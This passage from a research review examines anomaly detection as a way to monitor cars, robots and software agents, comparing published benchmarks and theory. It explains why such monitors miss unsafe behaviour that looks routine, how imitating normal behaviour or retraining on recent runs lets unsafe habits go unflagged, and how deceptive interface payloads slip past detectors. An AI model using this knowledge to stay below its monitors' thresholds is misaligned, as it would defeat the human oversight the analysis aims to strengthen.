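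The paper's 84% figure is a precision at 100, meaning that 84 of the 100 top-ranked windows matched the rules, although the paper describes it as the share of rule-based anomalies detected. Those 84 windows are only 15% of the 550 rule-based anomalies, and a list of 100 could not have contained more than 18% of them. The comparison with chance is also puzzling, because 12 of 100 randomly drawn windows matched the rules, while a rate of 2% should give about two. The team may have relaxed the rules' cut-offs for this test, which would make more windows match. Deep Isolation Forest's list therefore had either 7 or 42 times as many matches as a random one, depending on which rate is right.

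A more serious limitation is that the rules use the same features as the detector. For example, a window with a large change of speed on a snowy road is far from the rest of the data and also matches a rule. The test shows that the forest can find such combinations without being given the rules, but it does not show that the forest can find dangers the rules omit. Any such danger among the other 16 windows would have counted as a mistake. The team also watched video of the highest-scoring windows and found real hazards, including sudden braking after the car in front changed lanes without signalling, but did not report how many of the clips were harmless.

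Lyu, Fu and Bayen (2026) combined a transformer with an Isolation Forest in *Unsupervised Anomaly Detection in Multi-Agent Trajectory Prediction via Transformer-Based Models*. They used 28,982 five-second scenes from a 640-metre stretch of the US 101 freeway, each with one car and up to six neighbours. The transformer receives the positions and speeds of all the cars for 2.5 seconds and predicts the next 2.5 seconds. Its predictions were off by 1.28 metres on average, compared with 1.95 metres for a recurrent network.

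For each car and moment, the error is the distance between the predicted and actual positions plus half the difference in speed. A car that is 2 metres from its predicted position and 1 metre per second faster than predicted has an error of 2.5. Lyu and colleagues chose the version that passes only the largest error in each scene to the Isolation Forest. With one number per scene, the forest probably adds little to a simple threshold on the error. It ranks scenes in much the same order as the error does, except that it may also slightly raise the scores of scenes with the smallest errors.

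Lyu and colleagues then tested whether high-scoring scenes were physically riskier. The table gives rank correlations, which are 1 when two rankings are identical, 0 when they are unrelated and −1 when one is the reverse of the other.

| Safety measure | Correlation with anomaly score |
|---|---|
| Harsh closing on another car | 0.31 |
| Variation in relative speed | 0.30 |
| Shortest time to collision | −0.24 |
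| Smallest gap to the car ahead or behind | −0.16 |
| Sideways movement | 0.14 |

All five correlations have the expected sign but are weak. Even in the strongest, a scene's rank on one measure accounts for only about 10% of the variation in its rank on the other. Lyu and colleagues expected modest correlations because the usual safety measures compare two vehicles at a time and so miss risks that involve several. Another likely reason is that dangerous driving can be predictable. A car that approaches a stationary queue at constant speed is easy to forecast until it brakes or crashes.

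The detector flagged 388 scenes that time-to-collision and statistical baselines had missed, including some in which a car braked in reaction to others while drifting sideways. Nobody labelled these scenes as dangerous or harmless, so they may be real hazards or false alarms. Lyu and colleagues also report that the ranking hardly changed when they set the contamination to 0.10, 0.15 or 0.20. This is weak evidence of stability, because the contamination setting normally changes only the threshold for flagging a scene.

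### Robots and thresholds that move with the task

Many robots now learn a task by imitating human demonstrations, which show only successes. In *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?*, Xu, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) at the Toyota Research Institute tested whether successes are enough to train a failure detector. They compared nine ways of scoring a robot's behaviour. Their system, FAIL-Detect, scores behaviour without an Isolation Forest or a transformer, but its method of setting thresholds would work with either.

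The most consistent score came from a network that learns to turn observations from successful runs into random noise that follows a standard bell curve. Each observation combines camera images with the robot's own state. An unfamiliar observation tends to produce values improbably far from zero, so the anomaly score is the sum of the squares of all the values. With two values instead of hundreds, a familiar observation might become 0.5 and −1, which scores 1.25, and an unfamiliar one might become 3 and −2, which scores 13.

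FAIL-Detect sets its threshold from other successful runs, as follows:

1. Divide the runs into two groups.
2. In the first group, average the scores at each moment t to get μₜ.
3. For each run in the second group, find the largest departure from this average at any moment.
4. Choose a width h that 95% of these largest departures do not exceed.
5. In a new run, raise an alarm if the score at moment t is above μₜ + h.

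For example, suppose h is 2 and the average score is 3 while the robot reaches for a towel and 8 while it folds it. A score of 6 would set off an alarm during the reach but not during the fold. For some tasks, the width also changes over time to reflect how much normal scores vary.

This procedure is a form of conformal prediction, which sets limits that hold with a chosen probability whatever the distribution of the scores. Because step 3 takes the largest departure in the whole run, at least 95% of new successful runs should finish without a false alarm, however many readings they contain. The new runs must come from the same conditions as the old ones. If h is the largest of n departures, a new run stays within it with a probability of at least n/(n + 1), so a 95% guarantee needs at least 19 old runs. The tests on real robots used 12 to 23 runs for this step, and 12 runs can guarantee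 only 92%.

Xu and colleagues tested the system on four simulated tasks, such as placing a square nut on a peg, and on two real ones, folding a towel and cleaning up a spill. They report balanced accuracy, which is the average of recall and the share of successful runs without an alarm. Random guessing would score 50%. The system averaged about 76% in simulation and 74% on the real robots. These averages take the best score in each setting, which an operator would not know in advance. If false alarms stayed at the intended 5%, a balanced accuracy of 76% would mean a recall of only 57%.

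Replacing a fixed threshold with a moving one often helped a rival detector as well. On the nut task, where a successful run took 151 steps, the change cut the average time before an alarm from 352 steps to 119. Alarms came earlier in all eight simulated settings, but a weighted measure of accuracy improved in five and fell in three.

Changed conditions hurt failure detection more on real robots than in simulation. Raising a simulated camera by 10 centimetres during a run did little harm. On the real robots, the team crumpled the towel and put an unfamiliar blue spatula beside it, or replaced the white cleaning towel with a green one. Most scoring methods then did worse with the old thresholds, and some flagged nearly every run, including the successful ones. Thresholds based on successful runs in the new conditions worked better, but someone has to collect those runs first. Xu and colleagues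 add that many successful runs in the new conditions were slow or jerky and perhaps deserved to count as failures.

Other robot studies found that some faults barely change the score. In *Reliable Robotic Task Execution in the Face of Anomalies* (2025), a robot arm reached for a door handle while a detector compared camera images with those from earlier runs. The team chose the threshold using 692 labelled frames, 20% of them anomalous. The detector could catch a hand blocking the way, but in one example it missed the arm's collision with the handle. An image of a collision may look much like an image of success, because the task is to reach the handle. Grambow and colleagues reliably detected only severe failures in a polishing task and missed subtler ones.

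### Three agent studies with different results

Isolation Forest has performed very differently across studies of software agents. For MAADBench, the escape-room benchmark, Ma and colleagues ran the agents on each of five language models. They tested 25 detectors on 17,180 actions, 19.7% of which were wrong. Isolation Forest had an AUROC of 0.54, barely better than chance. XGBoost reached 0.88. It is a supervised method that builds decision trees in sequence, each correcting the errors of earlier ones.

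Pathak and colleagues at IBM Research scored whole runs by their stock-market and research-writing agents. Isolation Forest classified 89% of the runs correctly in each dataset. XGBoost reached 98% on the stock-market runs and 95% on the research-writing runs.

The third study, *AegisUI* (Uddin and Hajira, 2026), concerns agents that design a user interface as they work. These agents send a structured file, or payload, that lists the buttons, forms and data to display. A payload can follow all the formatting rules and still deceive the user, for instance with a "View invoice" button that deletes an account. Uddin and Hajira generated 3,000 harmless payloads and 1,000 malicious ones. Of the 200 malicious payloads in the test set, Isolation Forest caught 87, an autoencoder trained only on harmless payloads caught 147, and a supervised random forest caught 148.

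The table compares the three Isolation Forests. Several entries are calculated from the published figures, and the last row assumes that recall and the false-positive rate would not change.

| | MAADBench | IBM, stock-market agents | AegisUI |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the forest scored | One action | One run | One payload |
| Share of cases that were anomalous | 20% | 62% | 25% |
| Recall | 0.28 | 0.97 | 0.44 |
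| False-positive rate | 0.16 | 0.23 | 0.05 |
| Precision | 0.28 | 0.87 | 0.76 |
| Precision if 1% of cases were anomalous | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.09 |

### Features that reveal the fault

Much of the disagreement comes from what the features measured. IBM's counts of steps and tool calls measured almost the same thing as its rule against repeated calls, which about half of the anomalous stock-market runs broke. The forest also learned only from normal runs, which by definition contained no repeated calls. A run stuck in a loop therefore had more steps than almost any run in the training data, and an Isolation Forest is good at finding extreme values.

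In MAADBench, each row had 384 columns for an embedding of the text and about a dozen for response times and token counts. A random cut would therefore use an embedding column about 97% of the time. The embedding covered everything the agents had written up to that point, not only the action under test, so one wrong number late in a run would hardly change it.

A more detailed representation does not necessarily solve this problem. *Tracing Agentic Failure from the Flow of Success* represented each step of an agent's run by a language model's internal activations and looked for the steps that caused a run to fail. An Isolation Forest trained on successful runs had an AUROC of 0.59. The paper's own method, which models how the activations change from step to step, reached 0.63, and GPT-5, when asked to find the faulty steps, scored 0.52. In Advani's tests of Trajectory Guard, described earlier,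 an Isolation Forest on averaged embeddings did worse than flagging every run.

AegisUI falls between the other two. Some of its 18 features, such as a count of words like "password" and a flag for links to sensitive data, target particular attacks. Other attacks barely affect any feature. One feature divides the number of mismatched buttons by the number of components on the screen, so one deceptive button among 20 components scores only 0.05. Uddin and Hajira explain that the forest finds payloads outside the normal range, while an attack that changes one or two labels usually stays inside it. Most of the attacks that the supervised random forest missed were also small edits of this kind, although it caught every attack that flooded the screen with extra components.

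### What the labels marked

The labels in two of the three studies mainly mark poor performance. Picking the wrong clue or converting a temperature into the wrong unit in MAADBench's imaginary escape rooms is not dangerous. Ma and colleagues also found that between 8% and 30% of wrong actions, depending on the language model, occurred in puzzles that the agents went on to solve. Detectors trained without labelled anomalies were often worse at detecting mistakes in failed puzzles than in solved ones, so their scores were a poor guide to which mistakes mattered.

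IBM's labels cover software errors, repeated calls and departures from the path an expert expected. Some of this behaviour is wasteful, but some can be sensible. An agent that compares two companies might call the share-price tool once for each, which would make the run anomalous under the rule against repeats. An agent that reached the answer by a different but equally good route could also count as having drifted.

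AegisUI is the only one of the three whose labels mark attempts to harm the user. But its developers invented both the attacks and the features, and did not test an attacker who knew the features and tried to avoid them. They describe their results as a controlled baseline, not a guarantee of how the detectors would perform in deployment.

### Base rates and thresholds

Anomalies were common in all three studies, which makes masking more likely. A tree built on 256 rows would contain about 50 wrong actions in MAADBench and 64 malicious payloads in AegisUI. IBM's forest avoided this because it was trained only on normal runs. Pathak and colleagues also tuned their detectors on a validation set, so labels indirectly helped the forest somewhat.

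How good an accuracy figure is depends on how common anomalies are in the data. In IBM's stock-market data, flagging every run would be right 62% of the time, so an accuracy of 89% is a real improvement. The MAADBench forest's accuracy of 74% is lower than the 80% that a detector would get by never raising an alarm.

IBM's forest has the highest precision in the table mainly because most of the runs in its data were anomalous. The published figures imply that it flagged 63 of 271 normal stock-market runs. If only 1% of runs were anomalous, about 4% of its alarms would be correct. At the same rate, 9% of alarms from AegisUI's forest would be correct, even though it missed more than half of the attacks, because it flagged only 28 of 600 harmless payloads.

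The thresholds also came from different sources. Ma and colleagues set each detector's threshold so that it flagged as many actions as the test set was known to contain anomalies. This makes precision and recall equal, and both were 0.28 for Isolation Forest, 0.59 for XGBoost and 0.18 for random guessing. An operator would not know the number of anomalies in advance.

AegisUI used scikit-learn's "auto" setting for its forest, which fixes the threshold at 0.5, and this may explain part of the low recall. The forest ranked payloads fairly well, with an AUROC of 0.82 compared with 0.86 for the autoencoder, but at that threshold it missed 113 of the 200 attacks. The autoencoder's threshold was the 95th percentile of its scores on harmless training payloads, which is easier to justify because it comes from the data.

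### The supervision gap in MAADBench

MAADBench also shows how much labels improve detection. The table gives the best detector at each level of supervision.

| Training data | Best detector | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| No labels | Gemma 4 E4B, a language model acting as judge | 0.60 |
| Normal actions only | DOMINANT, a neural network for graphs | 0.70 |
| 5% of anomalies labelled | DeepSAD, a neural network | 0.80 |
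| All actions labelled | XGBoost | 0.88 |

The gap between the first and last rows is 0.28. Ma and colleagues compare this with a gap of about 0.20 on ADBench, the collection of tabular datasets, and conclude that faults in agents are particularly hard to find without labels. Without examples in the prompt, larger language models were not clearly better than smaller ones at judging anomalies. With three normal and three anomalous examples, the best model reached only 0.63 and used roughly a hundred times as much computation as conventional detectors.

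Some of the gap probably arises because some kinds of action fail more often than others. Agents got the final instrument reading wrong 43% of the time but misjudged whether a puzzle was solved only 0.5% of the time. A detector could get a good overall AUROC by giving every final reading a high score, even if it couldn't tell a wrong reading from a right one. Ma and colleagues also report AUROC separately for each of the seven action types, which removes this advantage. Averaged across the types, XGBoost falls from 0.88 to 0.78 and DOMINANT from 0.70 to 0.45, slightly worse than chance. Isolation Forest hardly changes, at 0.53.

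Measured this way, the best detector without labels is a larger Gemma model, with an average of 0.64, so the gap is 0.14 instead of 0.28. These averages are rough because action types with very few errors count as much as the others. Labels still help, but perhaps half of their apparent benefit comes from learning which actions are error-prone, and an operator could learn that by counting failures.

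### Early errors and changes of model

One mistake by an agent often leads to others. If an agent in the escape room picks a fake clue, the next agent may solve the wrong problem, and a third may then add the wrong number to a thermometer reading. An alarm at the first mistake could prevent the rest. Ma and colleagues measured recall at each position in such chains:

| Detector | First error | Middle errors | Last error |
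|---|---|---|---|
| Isolation Forest | 0.41 | 0.67 | 0.05 |
| XGBoost | 0.38 | 0.65 | 0.67 |
| DOMINANT | 0.53 | 0.40 | 0.02 |
| Average of all detectors | 0.29 | 0.47 | 0.29 |

Isolation Forest caught slightly more first errors than XGBoost, despite its much lower AUROC. DOMINANT caught the most first errors of any detector but still missed almost half. Isolation Forest was much weaker on the last error in a chain, catching only 5%. Flagging the same number of actions at random would have caught nearly a fifth, so the forest must have scored these errors as more ordinary than most actions. Many were probably wrong final readings, which are short calculations that look much the same whether right or wrong. XGBoost could learn from the labels that this step often fails.

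Detection also depended on the language model inside the agents, and was generally easier with DeepSeek-R1 and harder with OpenAI's GPT models. The AUROC of one language-model judge varied by almost 0.38 between models, while detectors trained with labelled anomalies varied less. The models also made different mistakes. DeepSeek-R1 picked the right clue only 46% of the time, compared with at least 97% for the other four, but it never chose the wrong puzzle to attempt next. GPT-5.4 got that choice wrong about a third of the time.

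A more capable model can make different mistakes, not just fewer. Claude Opus 4.8 had the highest overall success rate, with 89% of its actions correct, but GPT-4.1 was better than GPT-5.4 at choosing the next puzzle. An operator who upgrades an agent's model therefore needs to test the detector again, even if the new model is better at the task.

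## Why unusual behaviour is not the same as unsafe behaviour

A new language model can change an agent's habits without making the agent more dangerous. An anomaly detector responds to the change, while its operator cares about the danger. Behaviour can be usual or unusual, and safe or unsafe, which gives four cases:

| | Driving | Software agent |
|---|---|---|
| Usual and safe | Stopping at a red light | Searching a calendar before booking a meeting |
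| Unusual and safe | Boarding a ferry for the first time | Using a newly installed translation tool |
| Usual and unsafe | Following the car ahead too closely on every motorway trip | Copying passwords into a log file that all staff can open |
| Unusual and unsafe | Crossing into oncoming traffic | Deleting a company's live database |

A detector that flagged all unusual behaviour would catch an agent that unexpectedly deleted a database, but it would also flag harmless but unusual use of a translation tool and miss password copying that looked normal. Research papers sometimes fail to separate unusual behaviour from unsafe behaviour. *TraceAegis*, for example, sets out to determine whether an agent's run is "benign or abnormal", although a run can be both unusual and harmless.

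### What frequencies leave out

Unlabelled data show how often each kind of behaviour occurs, but frequency does not determine whether a behaviour is harmful. Suppose two companies use the same agent and have identical logs, in which the agent emails invoices to an outside accountant in 1 run in 1,000. One company hired the accountant, while the other forbids sending financial records to outsiders. An unsupervised detector trained on either log would give these runs the same score, so it would either raise a false alarm at the first company or miss a violation at the second. Collecting more logs would not help, because the two sets would still be identical.

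Zheng and colleagues call unsupervised anomaly detection "inherently subjective" because, without labels, people with different preferences may pick different anomalies from the same data, and no measure of error could settle the disagreement.

Bayes' theorem shows what is missing. For a run with behaviour x,

P(unsafe | x) = P(unsafe) × p(x | unsafe) / p(x).

An unsupervised detector estimates only the denominator, p(x). A low p(x) indicates danger only if unsafe runs produce x often enough. Suppose that in a million runs, an agent issues 10,000 refunds, 500 of them to the wrong customer, and uses a new tool 100 times, once with harmful results. Refunds are 100 times as common as uses of the tool, but a refund is five times as likely to be unsafe (5% versus 1%).

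Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, apply the same formula to a question that does not involve harm: whether an observation came from a different source than the training data. They argue that even here the answer depends on the ratio p(x | different source)/p(x), and that knowing p(x) generally gives no information about that ratio.

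### A perfect novelty detector

Suppose a detector never makes a mistake about whether a run is novel, and a fleet completes a million runs:

| Type of run | Number | Alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Safe and routine | 979,000 | No |
| Safe and novel | 20,000 | Yes |
| Unsafe and novel | 500 | Yes |
| Unsafe but apparently routine | 500 | No |

The detector raises 20,500 alarms, of which 500 are for unsafe runs, a precision of 2.4%. Its recall is 50%. At five minutes per alarm, reviewing them all takes about 1,700 hours, or 3.4 hours for each unsafe run found. The detector's AUROC is 1 for novelty but only 0.74 for unsafe runs.

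A better model could not improve these figures, because they depend on how many safe and unsafe runs are novel. If only 2,000 safe runs were novel, precision would rise to 20% and review would take about 210 hours, but recall would still be 50%. If all 1,000 unsafe runs were novel, recall would be 100%, but precision would be only 4.8%.

Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022), in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, ran a similar test on image classifiers. They simulated a perfect detector of unfamiliar images and counted how many of the classifier's errors it would catch. Their 54 tests combined two neural networks with 27 sets of unfamiliar images. In the 18 tests that used kinds of object the classifier had not been trained on, the detector's median recall was below 0.93. In at least half of these tests, then, it missed more than 7% of the errors, all of them on familiar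 images. Recall was lower when the unfamiliar images were altered or deliberately manipulated versions of familiar ones.

The perfect detector also rejected many correct answers. One classifier correctly labelled 94% of the original images and 80% of moderately brightened ones. Rejecting every brightened image would discard about four correct answers for each wrong one. A mislabelled photograph is not necessarily dangerous, so these tests concern reliability rather than harm. They still show the same two mismatches as the million runs.

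*Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) applies the distinction to software that finds the runway in images from a landing aircraft. It treats unfamiliar images as potential threats, not as failures, and judges a monitor by its safety gain (the dangerous cases the monitor filters out), residual hazard (the dangerous cases it lets through) and availability cost (the safe cases it wrongly rejects). For the million runs, the corresponding counts are 500, 500 and 20,000.

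### Why a perfect density model can still fail

Many novelty detectors use a model to estimate the probability density p(x) and treat low-density inputs as novel. *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection* (Le Lan and Dinh, 2020) shows that this method can fail even when the density estimate is exact.

Density is probability per unit of space, so a rare behaviour can have a high density if it always falls in a narrow range. Suppose 999 in 1,000 agent runs last between 0 and 1,000 seconds, with every duration equally likely. The remaining 1 in 1,000 stall until a timer stops them, between 1,200 and 1,201 seconds. The density is 0.999/1,000 per second for ordinary runs and 0.001/1 per second for stalled ones. Both are about 0.001, so a perfect density model gives a stalled run practically the same score as an ordinary one.

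Le Lan and Dinh give an example using coloured pixels. About 1 pixel in 1,000 is white and nearly all the others are shades of black, so most people would pick out the white ones as anomalies. But the black pixels are spread over 1,000 times as much of the colour space, so black and white have the same density. The only pixels with a lower density are a dark grey that is hard to tell from black.

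Density also depends on how engineers represent the data, much as Isolation Forest's scores depend on whether a column holds seconds or rates. Stretching the space around a point by a factor of four cuts the density there to a quarter. Suppose a normal observation has a density of 0.4 and a dangerous one 0.1. A reversible conversion, which loses no information, could swap the two densities by stretching the space around the normal observation fourfold and compressing the space around the dangerous one fourfold.

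Le Lan and Dinh prove that, under mild conditions, a reversible conversion of the data can give its points any chosen set of densities. When the data has two or more columns, a conversion can swap the densities of a normal point and an anomaly while leaving the overall distribution unchanged. This result applies to detectors that convert observations into values following a standard bell curve, such as the one that produces the most consistent score in the FAIL-Detect robot study. Even if the values follow the curve exactly, dangerous observations may lie near its centre.

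Le Lan and Dinh agree that people rarely choose a conversion in order to hide anomalies, but argue that data often passes through processes that nobody fully understands, such as a camera's tuning and image processing. Their theorems rule out a guarantee that a density model will detect anomalies, but such a model could still work on a particular machine, and FAIL-Detect did much better than chance.

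The proofs cover continuous data, such as sensor readings, and do not apply directly to an agent's tool calls. However, Le Lan and Dinh point out that the choice of categories has a similar effect. Suppose an agent deletes a database record in 10% of its steps, spread evenly over ten tables. If the log uses one name for all deletions, each deletion has a surprisal of 2.3. If it uses a different name for each table, the surprisal doubles to 4.6, although the agent's behaviour is the same.

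One way to avoid the problem is to divide p(x) by a second density that describes a background of possible anomalies. A reversible conversion changes both densities by the same factor, so their ratio stays the same. But choosing the background requires guessing what anomalies look like.

### Unfamiliar data with high likelihoods

Density models have also failed on real images. In *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018) trained a neural network called Glow on small photographs of animals and vehicles, then tested it on photographs of house numbers. They measured the result in bits per dimension, the base-2 surprisal divided by the number of values in the image. New photographs of animals and vehicles averaged 3.464 and house numbers averaged 2.389, so Glow gave the unfamiliar images a higher likelihood. Each image contains 3,072 values,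 so the difference is about 3,300 bits per image.

Two other types of density model gave similar results. In the reverse test, a model trained on house numbers did not give animals and vehicles a higher likelihood. *Input complexity and out-of-distribution detection with likelihood-based generative models* (2019) offers one explanation, which is that simpler images tend to get higher likelihoods. If the same is true of sensor data, a frozen robot with nearly constant signals could look more normal than a working one.

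*Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality* (Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues, 2019) proposes a test that flags unusually high likelihoods as well as unusually low ones. Suppose an agent has two actions and independently picks the first with probability 0.9 at every step. A typical 100-step run contains about ten of the less common action and has a surprisal of about 32.5 nats. A run that repeats the common action 100 times has a surprisal of only 10.5 nats. It is the most probable single sequence, but only about 1 run in 38,000 follows it. A typicality test would flag this run, which a detector that looks only for high surprisal would miss.

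The test worked on several of the image sets where ordinary likelihoods had failed, but its results still depend on how the data are represented. Le Lan and Dinh show that a reversible conversion of them can give every observation the same density, so every observation passes the test.

A more accurate density model can be a worse anomaly detector. In an example from Li and colleagues, normal data follow a bell curve centred on 0 and unfamiliar data follow one centred on 2, both with a standard deviation of 1. A model that matches the normal data exactly has an AUROC of 0.86, while one that wrongly places their centre far below zero has an AUROC of 0.92. The wrong model does better because it gives larger numbers higher anomaly scores, whereas the exact model also gives a high score to −3, where unfamiliar data almost never fall. But if the unfamiliar data were centred on −2, the wrong model's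 AUROC would be only 0.08. Choosing between the models therefore requires some knowledge of the anomalies.

Li and colleagues found a similar conflict in features that a neural network extracted from photographs. As they made a density model fit the normal data less well, it got steadily better at detecting unfamiliar images.

### When detection is learnable

In *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, Fang, Li and colleagues (2024) studied whether any algorithm trained only on normal data could avoid these problems. They call detection learnable if one such algorithm's results approach the best achievable as the training data grow, for every combination of normal and unfamiliar data under consideration.

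They proved that detection is not learnable if every combination is possible. The main obstacle is overlap, where the same observation can come from either source. Suppose an agent looks up customers by name in half of its normal runs and by account number in the other half. The anomalous runs might all use names, or they might all use account numbers. The normal runs are identical in both situations, so the algorithm produces the same detector:

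| Scores given by the detector | AUROC if anomalies use names | AUROC if anomalies use numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Higher for names | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| Higher for numbers | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| The same for both | 0.50 | 0.50 |

The best achievable AUROC is 0.75 in each situation, but no single detector reaches it in both, however many normal runs it learns from. Fang and colleagues also proved that detection can be unlearnable even when normal and anomalous data don't overlap, for instance when there are infinitely many possible inputs and the model's flexibility is limited.

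The positive results from Fang and colleagues depend on extra conditions. When the number of possible normal datasets is limited, detection is learnable if, for each dataset, a single detector can come close to the best result on both the normal data and every kind of unfamiliar data considered. Images whose content and style differ clearly from the training images can meet this condition. The researchers conclude that no algorithm will work everywhere and that different settings need different ones.

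Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, are more optimistic. They point out that detection works reasonably well in practice, and they analyse a weaker standard, non-uniform learnability. This roughly means that the amount of data needed may vary from case to case, with no single limit. Several of the negative results become positive under this standard. The weaker standard would not help with the customer look-ups, though, because no amount of normal data shows which kind of look-up the anomalies use.

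Both papers are about recognising unfamiliar data. Recognising unsafe behaviour is harder in one respect, because it almost certainly overlaps with routine behaviour. In the million-run example, half of the unsafe runs look exactly like routine ones.

### The semantic gap

In *Outside the Closed World* (2010), Robin Sommer and Vern Paxson argued that network intrusion detectors often don't give operators a report they can act on, a problem they called the "semantic gap". An alarm might show that traffic is unusual for a particular computer, but the operator needs to know whether an attack is under way. The answer can also depend on local policy, since a company may ban activity that a university allows.

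A high anomaly score does not show that an autonomous system behaved unsafely. An operator who learns that step 41 of a run had a surprisal of 7.3 still has to find out what the agent did and whether it was allowed. Even if the detector identifies the feature responsible, such as the run's use of 61,000 tokens, the operator cannot tell from that number whether the agent was reading a long contract or copying a customer database.

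### New tasks, new models and retraining

As a system gets better at coping with changes in its data, a larger share of its unusual runs are safe, so the detector's precision falls. Li and colleagues describe such changes as the norm for deployed models, which may have to handle images from a different hospital or lane markings in a different city. They add that users often want a system to cope with these changes, not just flag them.

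A software update can change a large share of runs overnight. Suppose a new language model makes an agent write a short plan before starting work in 30% of its runs. Out of a million runs, at least 300,000 would be novel but safe. If the detector flagged all of these and still caught 500 unsafe runs, its precision would be below 0.2%. Reviewing the alarms at five minutes each would take about 25,000 hours.

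The update can also change which situations are dangerous. Guérin and colleagues explain that two neural networks trained for the same task will probably make different errors, so the ideal monitor for one is probably not ideal for the other. Similarly, each language model behind the puzzle-solving agents in MAADBench had its own weak points.

Operators usually respond by retraining the detector on recent runs, but this can cause it to stop flagging unsafe behaviour. Suppose a detector flags any behaviour that occurs in fewer than 1% of its training runs, and its operator retrains it every week on the last four weeks of data. After an update, the agent starts making payments without the customer's confirmation in 2% of runs. A week later, this behaviour appears in 0.5% of the training runs, so the detector still flags it. After two weeks, it appears in 1%, so the detector no longer flags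 it.

Retraining removes false alarms by making recent behaviour count as normal. Without labels, it treats the skipped confirmations the same way as a harmless new habit that occurs equally often. Checking runs before adding them to the training data would prevent the skipped confirmations from being learned as normal, but it takes time.

The closest measured evidence comes from Guérin and colleagues, who trained a simple monitor for image classifiers in two ways. When the monitor's "normal" data included images that the classifier had got wrong, it caught 75% of later errors on average. Without those images it caught 77%, and its precision was 68% in both cases. The effect was small, but there were few bad examples. One classifier had misclassified only 127 of its 50,000 training images, whereas an unsafe habit present in 2% of runs would be about eight times as common.

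Training data may also contain unsuitable cases. Dario and colleagues checked 12,212 training images for their runway finder and found that only 7,868 fell within the landing conditions the system was designed for. They removed the rest before training. A novelty detector trained on the full set would have treated approaches outside those conditions as normal.

### Sending unusual cases to a reviewer

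Defenders of anomaly detection can reply that an alarm is meant to prompt a review, not to establish that behaviour is unsafe. Le Lan and Dinh themselves describe the aim as flagging unusual cases so that a user can assess them and gather more information if necessary.

The million-run example partly supports this reply. About 2.4% of the flagged runs are unsafe, compared with 0.05% of the others, so a flagged run is nearly 50 times as likely to be unsafe. Reviewers checking runs at random would need to read about 500,000 to find 500 unsafe ones, which would take about 42,000 hours instead of 1,700. Novelty therefore helps reviewers decide where to look, provided that unsafe behaviour really is more common among unusual runs. This is plausible for a well-tested system, whose developers have already fixed most of the routine faults, but less so just after an update.

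Whether reviewers can keep up depends on the size of the fleet. Reviewing the alarms from a million runs is about one full-time job if the runs are spread over a year, but it takes more than 200 people working eight-hour shifts if they all happen in a day. Reviewers also need enough information to judge each case correctly, and five minutes may not be enough to review a long run whose damage appears only later.

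Human review of alarms also works only if the harm can be delayed. An agent can hold an unusual email for five minutes while someone reads it, although this also delays many harmless emails. When a car has crossed into oncoming traffic, there is no time for review, so the alarm has to trigger an automatic response. At a precision of 2.4%, that response would be unnecessary about 40 times for every time it was needed, and a sudden stop on a motorway is itself dangerous.

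Reviewing alarms does not catch the 500 unsafe runs that look routine, and these runs are too rare for random checks to find many of them. Deliberately imitating normal behaviour would increase their number.

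## What labels, task context and rules add

To catch an unsafe run that looks routine, a detector needs information beyond how often behaviours occur. Developers can supply labelled anomalies, a record of which runs succeeded, a description of the task, or rules about what the system may do.

### A few labelled anomalies

DeepSAD, the best detector in MAADBench when 5% of the anomalies had labels, extends an earlier one-class method called Deep SVDD. Deep SVDD trains a neural network to map normal data close to a fixed centre, and an observation's anomaly score is its distance from that centre after mapping. *Deep Semi-Supervised Anomaly Detection* (2019), which introduced DeepSAD, adds a term that pushes labelled anomalies away from the centre. In the notation of *From Unsupervised to Semi-supervised Anomaly Detection Methods for HRRP Targets* (2021), a study of radar signals, slightly simplified,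 training minimises

L = (1/(n + m)) × [Σ dᵢ² + w Σ (dⱼ²)^yⱼ] + a penalty on large network weights.

The first sum covers n unlabelled observations and the second covers m labelled ones. Each d is a distance from the centre, and w is the weight of labelled examples. For a labelled anomaly, y is −1, so the loss contains the inverse of the squared distance. A labelled anomaly adds 4w to the second sum when it is half a unit from the centre but only 0.25w at two units, so training moves it outwards. Labelled anomalies can be far from the centre in different directions, so they need not resemble one another. Without labels, the second sum disappears and the method becomes Deep SVDD.

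The label can also be +1, for behaviour that a reviewer has confirmed as normal. Operators can use this label to reduce false alarms on novel safe behaviour. For example, once a reviewer has cleared the first few runs with a new translation tool, training pulls those runs, and probably similar ones, towards the centre.

Unlabelled copies of an anomaly weaken the effect of its label. Suppose the same fault appears in 4 labelled runs and 100 unlabelled ones, and the network can place it anywhere. At squared distance D, these runs add 100D + 4w/D to the loss, which is lowest when D = √(4w/100). With w = 1, D is 0.2. With only one unlabelled copy, it would be 2. Engineers can compensate by raising the weight w, but this also magnifies the effect of any labelling mistakes.

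Detectors trained with a few labels can beat those trained with none. *ADBench* (2022) compared 30 detectors on 57 tabular datasets and found that, with only 1% of anomalies labelled, most semi-supervised methods outperformed the best unsupervised one. However, when the anomalies were artificial and all of one type, the best unsupervised method for that type beat even fully supervised detectors. Knowing what kind of anomaly to expect can therefore help more than labels. The study predates today's software agents and did not test detectors on sequences of actions.

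Labelling even one per cent can be expensive because someone has to find the anomalies first. If 1 run in 1,000 is unsafe, reviewers who pick runs at random need to check about 10,000 to find ten unsafe ones. At the $38 per run calculated earlier for one collection of agent runs, that would cost $380,000. Operators are more likely to get labels from known incidents and past alarms, which overrepresent faults that are easy to notice.

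DeepSAD still needs a threshold. *Multimodal Learning for Arcing Detection in Pantograph-Catenary Systems* (2026) uses DeepSAD to find electrical arcs between trains and overhead wires, and gives the 95th percentile of the training scores as an example threshold. That setting would produce about 50,000 alarms in a million similar runs.

### Manufactured anomalies

Developers can create anomalies instead of searching for them. *TrajAD* starts with successful agent runs from an existing collection covering reasoning, mathematics, programming, web browsing and tasks in simulated physical environments. It changes one step in each run, for example by giving a tool invalid parameters, adding a pointless loop or removing a tool the task requires. A language model then writes the remaining steps as if the agent had continued from there. Because the developers choose which step to change, they know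 the label and location of the error without manual annotation.

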